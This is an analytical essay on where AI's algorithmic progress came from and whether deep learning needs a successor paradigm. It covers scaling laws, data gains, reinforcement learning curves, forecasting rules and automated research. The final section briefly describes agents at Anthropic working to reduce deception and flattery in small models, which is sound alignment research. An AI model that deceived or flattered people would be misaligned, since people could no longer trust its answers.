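*Compute-equivalent gain* is the factor by which a better algorithm cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance. If a new design needs a seventh of the old one's compute, its gain is 7.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used this measure to find out where the efficiency of language models came from. They started with ablations, experiments that undo one improvement at a time, on a small transformer. They varied components such as the method for marking word order and the rule for adjusting weights, and recorded the compute each version needed to reach a given *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.

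Most changes gave a gain of less than 1.5×, and only a handful approached or exceeded 2×. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them, including the gain from replacing an LSTM (the standard recurrent network) with a transformer, predicts a total of 21.7×, but the combined changes gave only 7.9×. Even with generous allowances for better data and other improvements they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain only about 76×. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier estimated a gain of 22,000× for the years up to 2023.

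Scaling experiments supplied a possible explanation for the gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted the formula

loss − floor = A × compute^(−α),

where the floor is the loss that no model can avoid, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They found α = 0.093 for modern transformers, 0.089 for transformers with the components of 2017, and 0.067 for LSTMs. Cutting the avoidable loss by 10% therefore takes 3.1 times as much compute with a modern transformer and 4.8 times as much with an LSTM. The advantage of the transformer widens with scale, from 7.9 at an easy level of loss to 29 at a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute of leading models, it reaches about 77 in 2017 and several hundred in 2023.

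One other improvement became more valuable with scale. Developers have to divide their compute between a larger model and more training text. A rule published in 2020, named after the researcher Jared Kaplan, favoured larger models. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 increases both equally. In the current version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues divide the total gain at 2023 compute as follows:

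| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| All others | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, but only one of them looks like a switch to a new design. The other, the Chinchilla rule, changes the balance between model size and training data but keeps the transformer. These results support the idea that a rare successor can outweigh years of incremental research, but they show only one such successor in a decade rather than a series.

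### Why the baseline matters

When a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison. Suppose a company uses more compute each year to train the same design, a *mixture of experts* (a transformer that uses only part of its network for each piece of text). Its compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year even though the design hasn't changed, while its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2, so measured progress is zero.

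Algorithmic efficiency can therefore improve along a smooth exponential because of one old switch between algorithms, if its advantage grows as developers scale up compute. But the zero in this example may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixtures of experts also grows with compute, reaching an estimated 7 and 20 at large scales.

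The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. The largest LSTM in the experiments had 20.5 million weights, and the 2023 figure assumes more than ten thousand times the compute used in the experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this kind of extrapolation heroic. If the difference between the two values of α were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed at a point inside the measured range. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the total.

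Better tuning could also narrow the gap, because researchers spent years learning to scale transformers and did little comparable work on LSTMs. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers may have a larger advantage on longer ones.

### The case for many small steps

Ho and colleagues collected 231 results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. They estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.2, or roughly two years of progress at that rate. They found no slowdown after its introduction, which suggests that many later improvements kept efficiency rising.

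But their equation assumes that models and data become more effective by a constant percentage each year, and that the transformer has a fixed proportional advantage in loss. If that advantage actually grows with compute, the equation would attribute much of the growth to general progress in later years. The data can't show whether this happened, because better algorithms and larger budgets arrived together. The figure of 22,000 is an extrapolation of the average rate, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho later discussed an argument that the true rate could be up to nine times slower, and called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

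Experiments on data give better evidence for small steps. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a public model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12, and better model recipes gave 3.7.

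The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Researchers improved on this incrementally, and by 2025 they were scraping the whole web and training classifiers to pick out the pages that would help a model most.

Patel and Han found that data and model improvements had mostly separate effects on test scores, but that the compute savings did not multiply. Their joint estimate of 1.57× a year compounds to about 15× over six years, about a third of the 44× that multiplying the separate savings of 12× and 3.7× would give. They also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can tolerate worse text, and that most of the datasets they tested were drawn from the same pool of web pages.

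The two experimental studies conflict less than their headline results imply. Gundlach and colleagues started from an LSTM and measured loss on one fixed collection of text, so they could not detect the benefit of better data. Patel and Han missed the benefit of switching to the transformer because they started in 2019, when it was already standard. Both found single-digit gains at small scale from changes to the transformer itself. After 2017, therefore, pretraining improved mainly through better data and more compute, and new designs helped only modestly.

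### What developers added to the transformer

Scaled pretraining meant training one large transformer on broad text and using it for many tasks. Its returns fell from the beginning. As *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) explains, the compute needed to reach a target loss is proportional to

(target − floor)^(−1/α).

With α = 0.093, each halving of the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute. The curve has no bend where returns suddenly collapse, so it gives no date by which the field would need a successor. Lu and colleagues, who measured the variety of ideas rather than the return on compute, don't give a date either.

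Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model further on requests paired with good responses. Gundlach and colleagues list it among the methods that make a model more useful without making pretraining more efficient. It solved a different problem from pretraining, and researchers could adopt it without first exhausting or abandoning pretraining.

Reasoning models are the best candidate for a new S-curve since the transformer. Epoch AI found that the best scores on a general capability index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The first reasoning model, o1-mini, scored about 137. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 two years later, so the faster trend had continued at nearly 15 points a year.

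A straight line fitted the non-reasoning models well, which counts against the idea that reasoning models arrived because progress with the old approach had flattened. Ge and colleagues do infer such a flattening, but from the shape of their fitted curve. Epoch AI also cautions that, within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, models began writing out their reasoning, and companies used more compute on each answer. The data can't separate the effects of these changes.

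Agents are even harder to isolate, and nobody has measured a separate curve for them. They combine a reasoning model with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and let it act over many steps. Developers train both reasoning and these abilities largely through reinforcement learning. The only metric on which Epoch AI found no acceleration allows models five attempts at a task and no external tools, which hints that tools matter. But that metric has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

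### The sigmoid in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning does produce S-curves within a single training run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, each of them one chip running for an hour, on finding out how performance depends on compute. They fitted the formula

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

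R is the share of held-out problems that the model solves after compute C, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply performance rises. If B is 2, close to the value for their best recipe, doubling compute from C_mid takes the model from 50% to 80% of its possible gain, and doubling it again takes the model to only 94%.

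When Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, it also closely predicted the results of the remaining 50,000.

However, the ceiling was specific to the model and recipe, not inherent in reinforcement learning. With one early recipe, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer chains of reasoning and larger batches of problems also raised it. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Other changes, such as averaging the results differently, mainly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling. Some flattening was inevitable, because the model trained repeatedly on a fixed set of problems and no score can exceed 100%.

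Later work found that the plateau is easy to miss. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both a sigmoid and a formula without a ceiling, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. The two were almost indistinguishable over the fitted range. When they continued training to nearly twice the compute, a model trained on mathematics followed the formula without a ceiling more closely, while a model trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the sigmoid predicted. They also note that in April 2026 Meta reported gains without a visible ceiling for its Muse Spark model.

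Results from Cheng and colleagues support the view that reinforcement learning is an extension of pretraining. After training on mathematics, their model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24. Only 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model, and some of those strategies might have appeared with more attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has, which would explain why a better pretrained model can raise the ceiling on what reinforcement learning achieves. A plateau in one run is therefore weak evidence about the trend across generations, since developers can start the next run with a stronger model and harder problems.

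### Rising spending on compute

Much of the trend may owe more to larger budgets than to any of these approaches. Ho and colleagues estimate that the physical compute used to train leading language models grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, compared with the 22,000-fold gain they estimate from algorithms. In a separate calculation, they attribute 60–95% of the improvement in performance to scaling and the rest to algorithms.

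Even the algorithmic gains depended on spending. For someone limited to 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total algorithmic gain of perhaps a factor of 20, compared with a factor of 32 from a decade of Moore's law. Reinforcement learning has also needed rising budgets. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for that stage in o3 as in o1.

Conversely, without the transformer, much of the money would have bought little. Recurrent networks could not spread the work on a long text across many chips, and their loss fell more slowly than the transformer's as compute increased. Patel and Han think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable. As with the costs of solar panels, the share credited to each factor depends on the order in which one counts them.

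Reasoning models are the main evidence that training budgets alone don't explain progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, although each answer then takes more compute to produce. Epoch AI also points to a year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely cause.

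Whether premise 3 holds depends on what counts as a switch, as it did for transistors. If a switch requires a new physical or mathematical principle, deep learning has had none since 2012, because every approach in the table trains a neural network by adjusting its weights to reduce errors or earn rewards. If a new architecture is enough, language models have had one switch, the transformer. If a switch is whatever speeds up the trend, reasoning qualifies on most of Epoch AI's metrics, but the transformer may not. Ho and colleagues compared the pace of algorithmic progress before and after several dates and found a pronounced difference only at the start of 2017, months before the transformer appeared.

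## Whether deep learning's trend needs another switch

Premise 4 is that AI's progress can continue only if the field makes further switches. The best-known critics of today's language models mostly claim instead that these models will never reach human-level intelligence, however much they improve. Neither claim implies the other. For example, the time horizons METR measures on software tasks could keep doubling for years while robots still couldn't clean a kitchen.

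### Current methods are enough

Scott Alexander defends a cautious version of this view in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the second of two Astral Codex Ten essays from May 2026. He leaves open whether language models can become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He argues that these models still improve with more compute, so extrapolating their progress is the best forecast available and laboratories have no reason yet to risk a new approach.

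Results since then support him. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for close to a century (Klainerman, 2026, *AI will not make mathematicians obsolete*). According to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026), OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have thought it time to panic if an AI solved such a problem. He objects to people who deny that AI can do something and then, once it has, insist that nobody ever doubted it.

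The proof is weaker evidence about methods than about results. The model is unreleased, so outsiders can't tell how much its training differed from other laboratories'. Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning unusually well because its answers can be checked.

### Another sub-paradigm

Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs to develop world models, told an audience at Brown University (2026) in April that the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS". One of his arguments compares quantities of data, as reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large language model trains on 20–30 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, of about three bytes each. That is 60–90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 2 megabytes a second:

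16,000 × 3,600 × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes.

LeCun compares the bytes in visual data and text, and concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone. But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. Children who are born blind also learn to reason without any visual data. And his conclusion doesn't apply to leading models, which train on more than text.

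LeCun's argument from robots is better. At a panel in Seoul in October, he said that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots struggle with household tasks that a 10-year-old can do without training (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*). He thinks language models lack a reliable grasp of physical cause and effect. AMI Labs' design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, predicts an abstract summary of an action's results rather than every visual detail, so that a machine can compare plans before it moves.

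That day LeCun also made an exception for mathematics and software, but said that elsewhere AI still replays knowledge that people have accumulated (박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). The exception is large because it covers the areas in which AI has recently improved most.

No one has yet shown that world models can fill the gap. Two days later Quentin Garrido, a researcher at AMI Labs, proposed combining them with models that turn images and instructions directly into movements, and cited research in which robots succeeded at 70% of their tasks, as 김 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*. That success rate is too low for factory work. The proposal also suggests that world models may add to existing methods, as reasoning did, rather than replace them.

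Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators and later OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the missing piece is generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and has the better career. He suspects that people have a better learning method, not just better inborn knowledge, because they learn mathematics and coding quickly even though both are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them.

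Sutskever called 2012–2020 an age of research and 2020–2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research, "just with big computers". He didn't believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He thought current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", and that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

Days later he qualified this, writing that scaling would keep bringing improvements and progress wouldn't stall, but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025)). Events over the following year fit the clarification better than the interview. The clarification also means that Sutskever doesn't support premise 4 as a claim about the trend. The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't refute him, because they show what models can do after enormous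 amounts of training. A better test would measure how many examples a model needs to learn an unfamiliar skill, and whether that number falls without a change of method.

### Something beyond deep learning

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for 25 years that AI needs *neurosymbolic* systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic. In April 2026, he declared in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that "The paradigm has changed". His evidence was the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. At its centre he found 3,167 lines of conventional code with 486 branch points, much of it a long series of if-then rules. He concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

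The leak shows that Claude Code contains rules, but not how much they contribute. One could measure this by running an old model in the new software and a new model in the old software. If Marcus is right, a leading company has already made one of the switches he wanted, during ordinary product development and without interrupting progress. Premise 4 would then be true but not much of an obstacle. However, Marcus calls this only the first of four steps, with better knowledge, reasoning and world models still to come.

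In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result amazing but doubts that the approach will generalise. Alpöge guided the work for months, and he and Claude relied heavily on Lean and its library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. Marcus compares the work to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and led to little else.

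His point about human guidance doesn't easily apply to the Navier–Stokes result, which OpenAI credits to its model. His point about checking is stronger, and he says he predicted it in 2024. Medicine and business have nothing like Lean to check answers, and METR also found that models did less well on open-ended tasks. This would explain why progress is uneven, but it doesn't show that the remedy lies outside deep learning.

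Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, calls combining neural networks with symbolic methods a stronger starting point than more spending on language models. Case and Danger provide some direct evidence in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. They built a program without a neural network and tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that measure reasoning on unfamiliar problems. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles for about $0.000035 each. Combined with the previous year's best neural entry, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. The contest restricts entrants to modest hardware, so the result supports cheap hybrid systems but is little evidence about whether the largest models need rules.

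### A rule for trends that nobody understands

Alexander's essays also offer a way to forecast without taking a side, Astral Codex Ten's rule that a trend should last about as long again as it already has. The rule follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a state has lasted T years and that we are observing it at a random moment of its life. It ends within x more years only if it has already used up more than T/(T + x) of that life. The chance of this is

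1 − T/(T + x) = x/(T + x).

| State | T (years) | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scaling, since 2019 | 7 | Ends within 2 years | 22% |
| No advance as large as the transformer, since 2017 | 9 | One arrives within 3 years | 25% |
| No advance as large as deep learning, since 2010 | 16 | One arrives within 5 years | 24% |
| Fast growth in clock speed, in 2004 | 16 | Ends within 1 year | 6% |
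| Rising air speed record, in 1976 | 70 | Ends within 1 year | 1.4% |

The first three rows reproduce Alexander's figures. He uses the middle row to argue that even people who think AGI needs another transformer should give it a one-in-four chance of arriving within three years. The arithmetic is correct, but the same formula also gives a one-in-four chance that the wait exceeds 27 years. Alexander treats the rule as an upper limit on the wait because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly. Chip research also gained many people, but they kept its trend steady without speeding it up.

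If the two events were independent, combining the two uses of the rule would give about a 54% chance that scaling ends before an advance as large as the transformer arrives. They aren't independent, since a slowdown would make laboratories search harder for such an advance. Still, the rule alone gives no reason to expect one before scaling ends.

The last two rows show the rule failing. Clock speeds had been climbing quickly since the late 1980s, so in 2004 the rule put the median end of the trend in 2020, but Intel changed course in 2004. In 1976 the rule would have predicted another 70 years of growth in the air speed record. Counting only from the first jet record in 1945 raises the predicted chance that the trend would end within a year to just 3%.

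This test is unfair, however, because any rule that makes an immediate end unlikely will look bad in the year a trend ends. For any trend, the forecast that it will last at least as long again is right during the first half of its life and wrong during the second. The rule is therefore right half the time, but nobody can use it to work out which half a trend is in. Engineers in 2004 had better information, because their chips were overheating and they knew why lower voltages would make the chips leak current.

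The rule assumes that we are asking at a random moment and know nothing about limits. It also needs an agreed starting date. Counting from AlexNet in 2012 lowers the 22% to about 12%, and counting from the first reasoning models in September 2024 raises it to more than half. Alexander accepts that understanding the process is better than relying on the rule.

### How quickly laboratories could switch

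If scaling stops working, Alexander expects "a few months of confusion" while laboratories try proposals they already have, after which progress would resume from where it left off. He says that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that the computers needed for this now exist.

Hardware lead times were much longer, but most of the 33 years that EUV lithography took went into light sources, mirrors and suppliers. A laboratory can change its training method without rebuilding its data centres, so hardware lead times are a poor guide to AI. Attention and chain of thought, which took two or three years, are better precedents.

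The advantage is smaller for approaches that need new hardware or data. Today's AI chips are good at doing many multiplications in parallel, and a method built on other operations could run badly on them. World models also need data about the results of physical actions. Robots have to produce much of this data in real time, whereas developers could copy text from the internet.

The comparison holds better for the supply of ideas. Chipmakers also had candidates in reserve and adopted them late, but most of the proposed successors to optical lithography failed. And AI may have fewer ideas in reserve than Alexander assumes. Sutskever told Patel that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room", leaving more companies than ideas.

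Sutskever thinks that testing an idea now takes little compute. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 graphics processors, which he equates to about two of today's. Patel asked how a company with 50 ideas would recognise the next transformer without testing them at large scale. This is a serious difficulty because the transformer's measured advantage over older networks grew with compute, so a small test would have understated it. The largest laboratories could run the bigger tests at once.

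A method that already works at small scale, runs on present chips and learns from available data could therefore plausibly take months, while one that lacks any of these would probably take years. Investors are already funding alternatives without waiting for scaling to fail. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, and AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion. Like the turbojet's inventors, both companies started while the old technology was still improving quickly.

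### Signs that returns are running out

An early forecast by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, shows how easily a trend can seem exhausted too soon. CSET looked at how often AI-written programs passed their tests. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the pass rate from about 65% to 75%. Extrapolation gave only 80% for $1 billion and 90% for $1 trillion. By the time CSET published those figures, the best actual results had already exceeded them, because users had found better ways to apply existing models. The curve held everything except compute fixed, so it left out such improvements.

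A flattening curve for one method is thus weak evidence that the overall trend is slowing. Stronger evidence would be several measures of capability slowing together while research effort kept growing, with new training methods failing to restore the pace. But in the latest measurements, from late 2026, METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index were both still following their faster recent trends. The main hint of a slowdown is Ramez Naam's four months of data on OpenAI's own work.

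Those measurements track progress over time, however, not research effort. By the definition Bloom and colleagues used for Moore's law, research productivity has fallen if the trend's growth rate doubled while research effort more than doubled. AI budgets have grown so fast that this has very likely happened. As with chips, falling productivity need not slow the trend as long as somebody keeps paying for more research.

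If investors withdraw, AI could slow down well before deep learning reaches a limit, much as aircraft stopped getting faster when few customers would pay for speed. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) writes that the Claude 5.5 models reportedly cost $10 billion to develop, and that in the six months to 13 November, shares fell 29% at Nvidia and 54% at CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. He thinks a bubble is bursting, though he admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. The falls don't necessarily mean that deep learning is near its limit, because share prices reflect expected profits, and competition can destroy profits while a technology improves, as it has for makers of solar panels.

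A slowdown caused by technical limits should look different from one caused by a lack of money. Sutskever expects a technical stall to look very similar at all the companies. If money were the problem, the companies that kept their funding should pull ahead of the rest.

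## Whether abundant automated researchers would find successors sooner

If a technical stall hit every AI company at once, they could search for a successor with far more research labour than chipmakers or disk makers ever had, because AI systems would supply much of it. According to Premise 5, this would not help, because no amount of incremental research finds a successor. To test that premise, we need to know how much of the wait for a successor is taken up by researchers' work, and whether AI can do that work.

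### How much of a lead time is labour

A lead time starts once somebody has found an idea and made it work once. It has four parts: developing the idea, running experiments, building the equipment or finished system, and getting customers to adopt it. Most of these involve both labour and waiting. Engineers design a mirror, then wait for a supplier to polish it. A researcher writes a training program in a day, then waits weeks while the chips run it.

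The table shows, in years, how much of two hypothetical lead times is research labour. The hardware technology takes 30 years, of which 40% is research labour, and the software technology takes 5 years, of which 70% is.

| Part | Hardware: labour | Hardware: waiting | Software: labour | Software: waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Experiments | 4 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Building | 3 | 7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
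| Adoption | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total | 12 | 18 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Total if labour is 100 times as productive | 0.12 | 18 | 0.035 | 1.5 |

Making labour 100 times as productive cuts the hardware lead time from 30 years to about 18, and the software lead time from 5 years to about 1.5. As in Amdahl's law, the part that doesn't speed up sets the minimum. Most of the saving comes from the first tenfold increase in productivity, which cuts the lead times to 19.2 and 1.85 years.

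Nobody has measured these shares for a real technology. For EUV lithography, developing the idea took about seven of the 33 years, but engineers also did a great deal of work in the later stages. Good simulations could shorten the wait by replacing some experiments, but researchers who proposed a hundred times as many experiments would lengthen the queue for the same machines.

Making researchers 100 times as productive is also different from having 100 times as many of them. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one person. She compares a tenfold gain to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. An AI that thinks faster is closer to this than a large group of AIs that have to coordinate.

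### Moving money to the bottleneck

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks that all contribute to progress. Machines can do a share γ of them, and at those tasks they produce C times as much per dollar as people. A third quantity, θ, measures the strength of bottlenecks. It is negative, and the further below zero it lies, the less good work on one task can make up for poor work on another. His equation for the rate of progress implies that machines speed up research by a factor of

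1 / (γ × C^(−b) + 1 − γ)^(1/b), where b = θ / (θ − 1).

This compares a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines in the best possible way with one that employs only people. If machines have a hundredfold cost advantage, the results are:

| Share of tasks that machines do | Strictest bottlenecks (b = 1) | Milder bottlenecks (θ = −1, b = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7× | 2.4× |
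| 70% | 3.3× | 7.3× |
| 90% | 9.2× | 28× |

With the strictest bottlenecks, the formula becomes Amdahl's law and gives the same speed-ups as the two invented lead times. With milder bottlenecks, the laboratory speeds up more, because it can move the money it saves on automated tasks to the tasks that people still do. This works for tasks that go faster with more money, but it does little when a customer wants to see two product generations before buying.

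Jones also finds that making AI slightly better at the tasks it already does speeds up research by the percentage improvement multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. In the 70% case with milder bottlenecks, that share has fallen to 19%, so a further 10% improvement speeds up research by only about 2%. To go much faster, the laboratory has to automate more tasks. Epoch AI has made a first attempt at listing the tasks in AI research, with over sixty in six categories, and rates how far current systems automate each one on a scale from 0 to 5. Such a list could eventually replace guesses about γ.

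### Searching many ideas at once

In 1997, SEMATECH's experts ranked the candidates to follow optical lithography and put three technologies that failed ahead of the one that succeeded. A field with abundant labour could work on all the candidates before choosing among them. If each neglected idea has a 1% chance of working, trying ten gives about a 10% chance of finding at least one that works, trying a hundred gives a 63% chance, and trying three hundred gives a 95% chance. Human researchers tend to crowd into a successful approach, as Lu and colleagues found in computer science, but a company can assign automated researchers to the ideas people have neglected.

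Old ideas may be the easiest place to look for successors. Neural networks spent decades out of favour before chips were fast enough and datasets large enough for them to work well, and few people would risk a career on retrying a method that failed ten years ago. Automated researchers could retry every shelved method each time computers improve, starting from papers that often explain what went wrong.

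The arithmetic assumes the attempts are independent. A thousand copies of one model may try the same few ideas and fail at them for the same reasons, in which case the thousandth attempt adds almost nothing. Testing hardware candidates also takes more than labour, since no number of researchers could have tested an X-ray mask without making one.

### Research that speeds itself up

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) asks what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of improving AI while the stock of chips stayed fixed. Each gain in efficiency would then let the same chips run more researchers. The equation that Bloom and colleagues use for research productivity shows when this loop accelerates. If the number of researchers grows in proportion to the level of the technology, A, then

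growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × A = α × A^(1−β).

Growth speeds up if β is below 1 and slows down if it is above 1. Bloom and colleagues put β well below 1 for chips and above 3 for the whole US economy. When a technology grows steadily, β equals the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of the technology, so Forethought compares those two rates for AI software. It estimates that efficiency doubles about every six months, midway between roughly eight months for training language models and four for running them. It thinks efficiency is probably growing faster than research effort, which would put β below 1.

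That estimate may be too favourable. The eight-month figure comes from Ho and colleagues and covers years in which compute grew enormously. According to Gundlach and colleagues, much of the gain in those years came from improvements that become more valuable with scale, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would get few of those. Researchers also had more compute for experiments each year, so crediting all the progress to their growing numbers makes β look lower than it is.

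Even a correct estimate would only describe progress within deep learning. Forethought looks at algorithms in general to gauge how fast progress might be after a switch to a very different kind of AI. Over several decades, close to half of the families of algorithms hardly improved on large problems. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled more than once a year. A successor to deep learning could belong to any of these groups, so a fast feedback loop in deep learning might not continue after the switch.

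### Compute for experiments

An AI researcher who has an idea still needs chips to test it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If progress scales as labour to the power 0.55, a hundred times the labour with no extra compute makes progress about 12.6 times as fast. This formula has no ceiling, since enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If compute is a strict bottleneck, labour adds nothing once every chip is running a worthwhile experiment. The two assumptions give similar answers for small changes in labour but very different ones for a hundredfold change, which no laboratory has yet observed.

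Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much compute it took to develop 36 pretraining innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that used significant compute, the amount required doubled every year. Researchers limited to eight modern AI chips, or to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, could still have developed half of the 36. However, these estimates cover only successes and leave out the compute used on failures, and a search through neglected ideas would consist mostly of failures.

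Small-scale tests can also mislead, because some designs show their full advantage only in large models. A search that kept only the best small models might discard the transformer's successor. Measuring how quickly each design's loss falls as compute increases, as Gundlach and colleagues did, would partly solve this problem, and automated researchers could do it for thousands of designs. But this method would have missed chain of thought, which helped only once models were very large.

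Forethought's more general reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs. If experiments stay the same size, a laboratory that needs half the compute for each one can run twice as many on the same chips. But if each new idea has to be tested on a larger model than the last, the larger experiments may use up all the compute saved.

### Ideas far from the current approach

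Today's AI systems learned what research looks like from papers about today's methods, so they may propose small variations on those methods. People have the same tendency, as the crowding in computer science shows. A company can at least instruct its models to look elsewhere, but the experiments so far on whether this works are not encouraging.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects human-level AI to come from something other than language models, thinks AI can greatly speed up coding, debugging and running experiments, but that a new paradigm depends on someone seeing the problem differently. In the invented software case, if AI speeds up all the labour except the 1.5 years spent on ideas, the lead time falls from 5 years to about 3, twice as long as in the original calculation. The search for the idea, which comes before the lead time, would not get shorter.

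The history of hardware gives reasons to doubt that insight is so separate. Hiroo Kinoshita began contributing to EUV lithography when he came across a paper from another field about mirrors. Jones cites the view that each researcher masters a shrinking share of what humanity knows. If that is right, a system that has read widely would have an advantage. Routine work can also lead to the answer. Intel's engineers tried insulators for two years before they found a way to deposit one that worked.

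AI has also supplied ideas in mathematics and computer science. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes their statement that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas. The three researchers checked and simplified those ideas. Current systems can therefore supply at least some insight, although in this case people had already chosen the problem.

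### Experiments with automated researchers

AI agents do best on research tasks that can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists other tasks on which agents outdid people, including speeding up the training of a small language model and using weak models to train stronger ones. In each of these cases, the agents could use a program to check whether they had improved.

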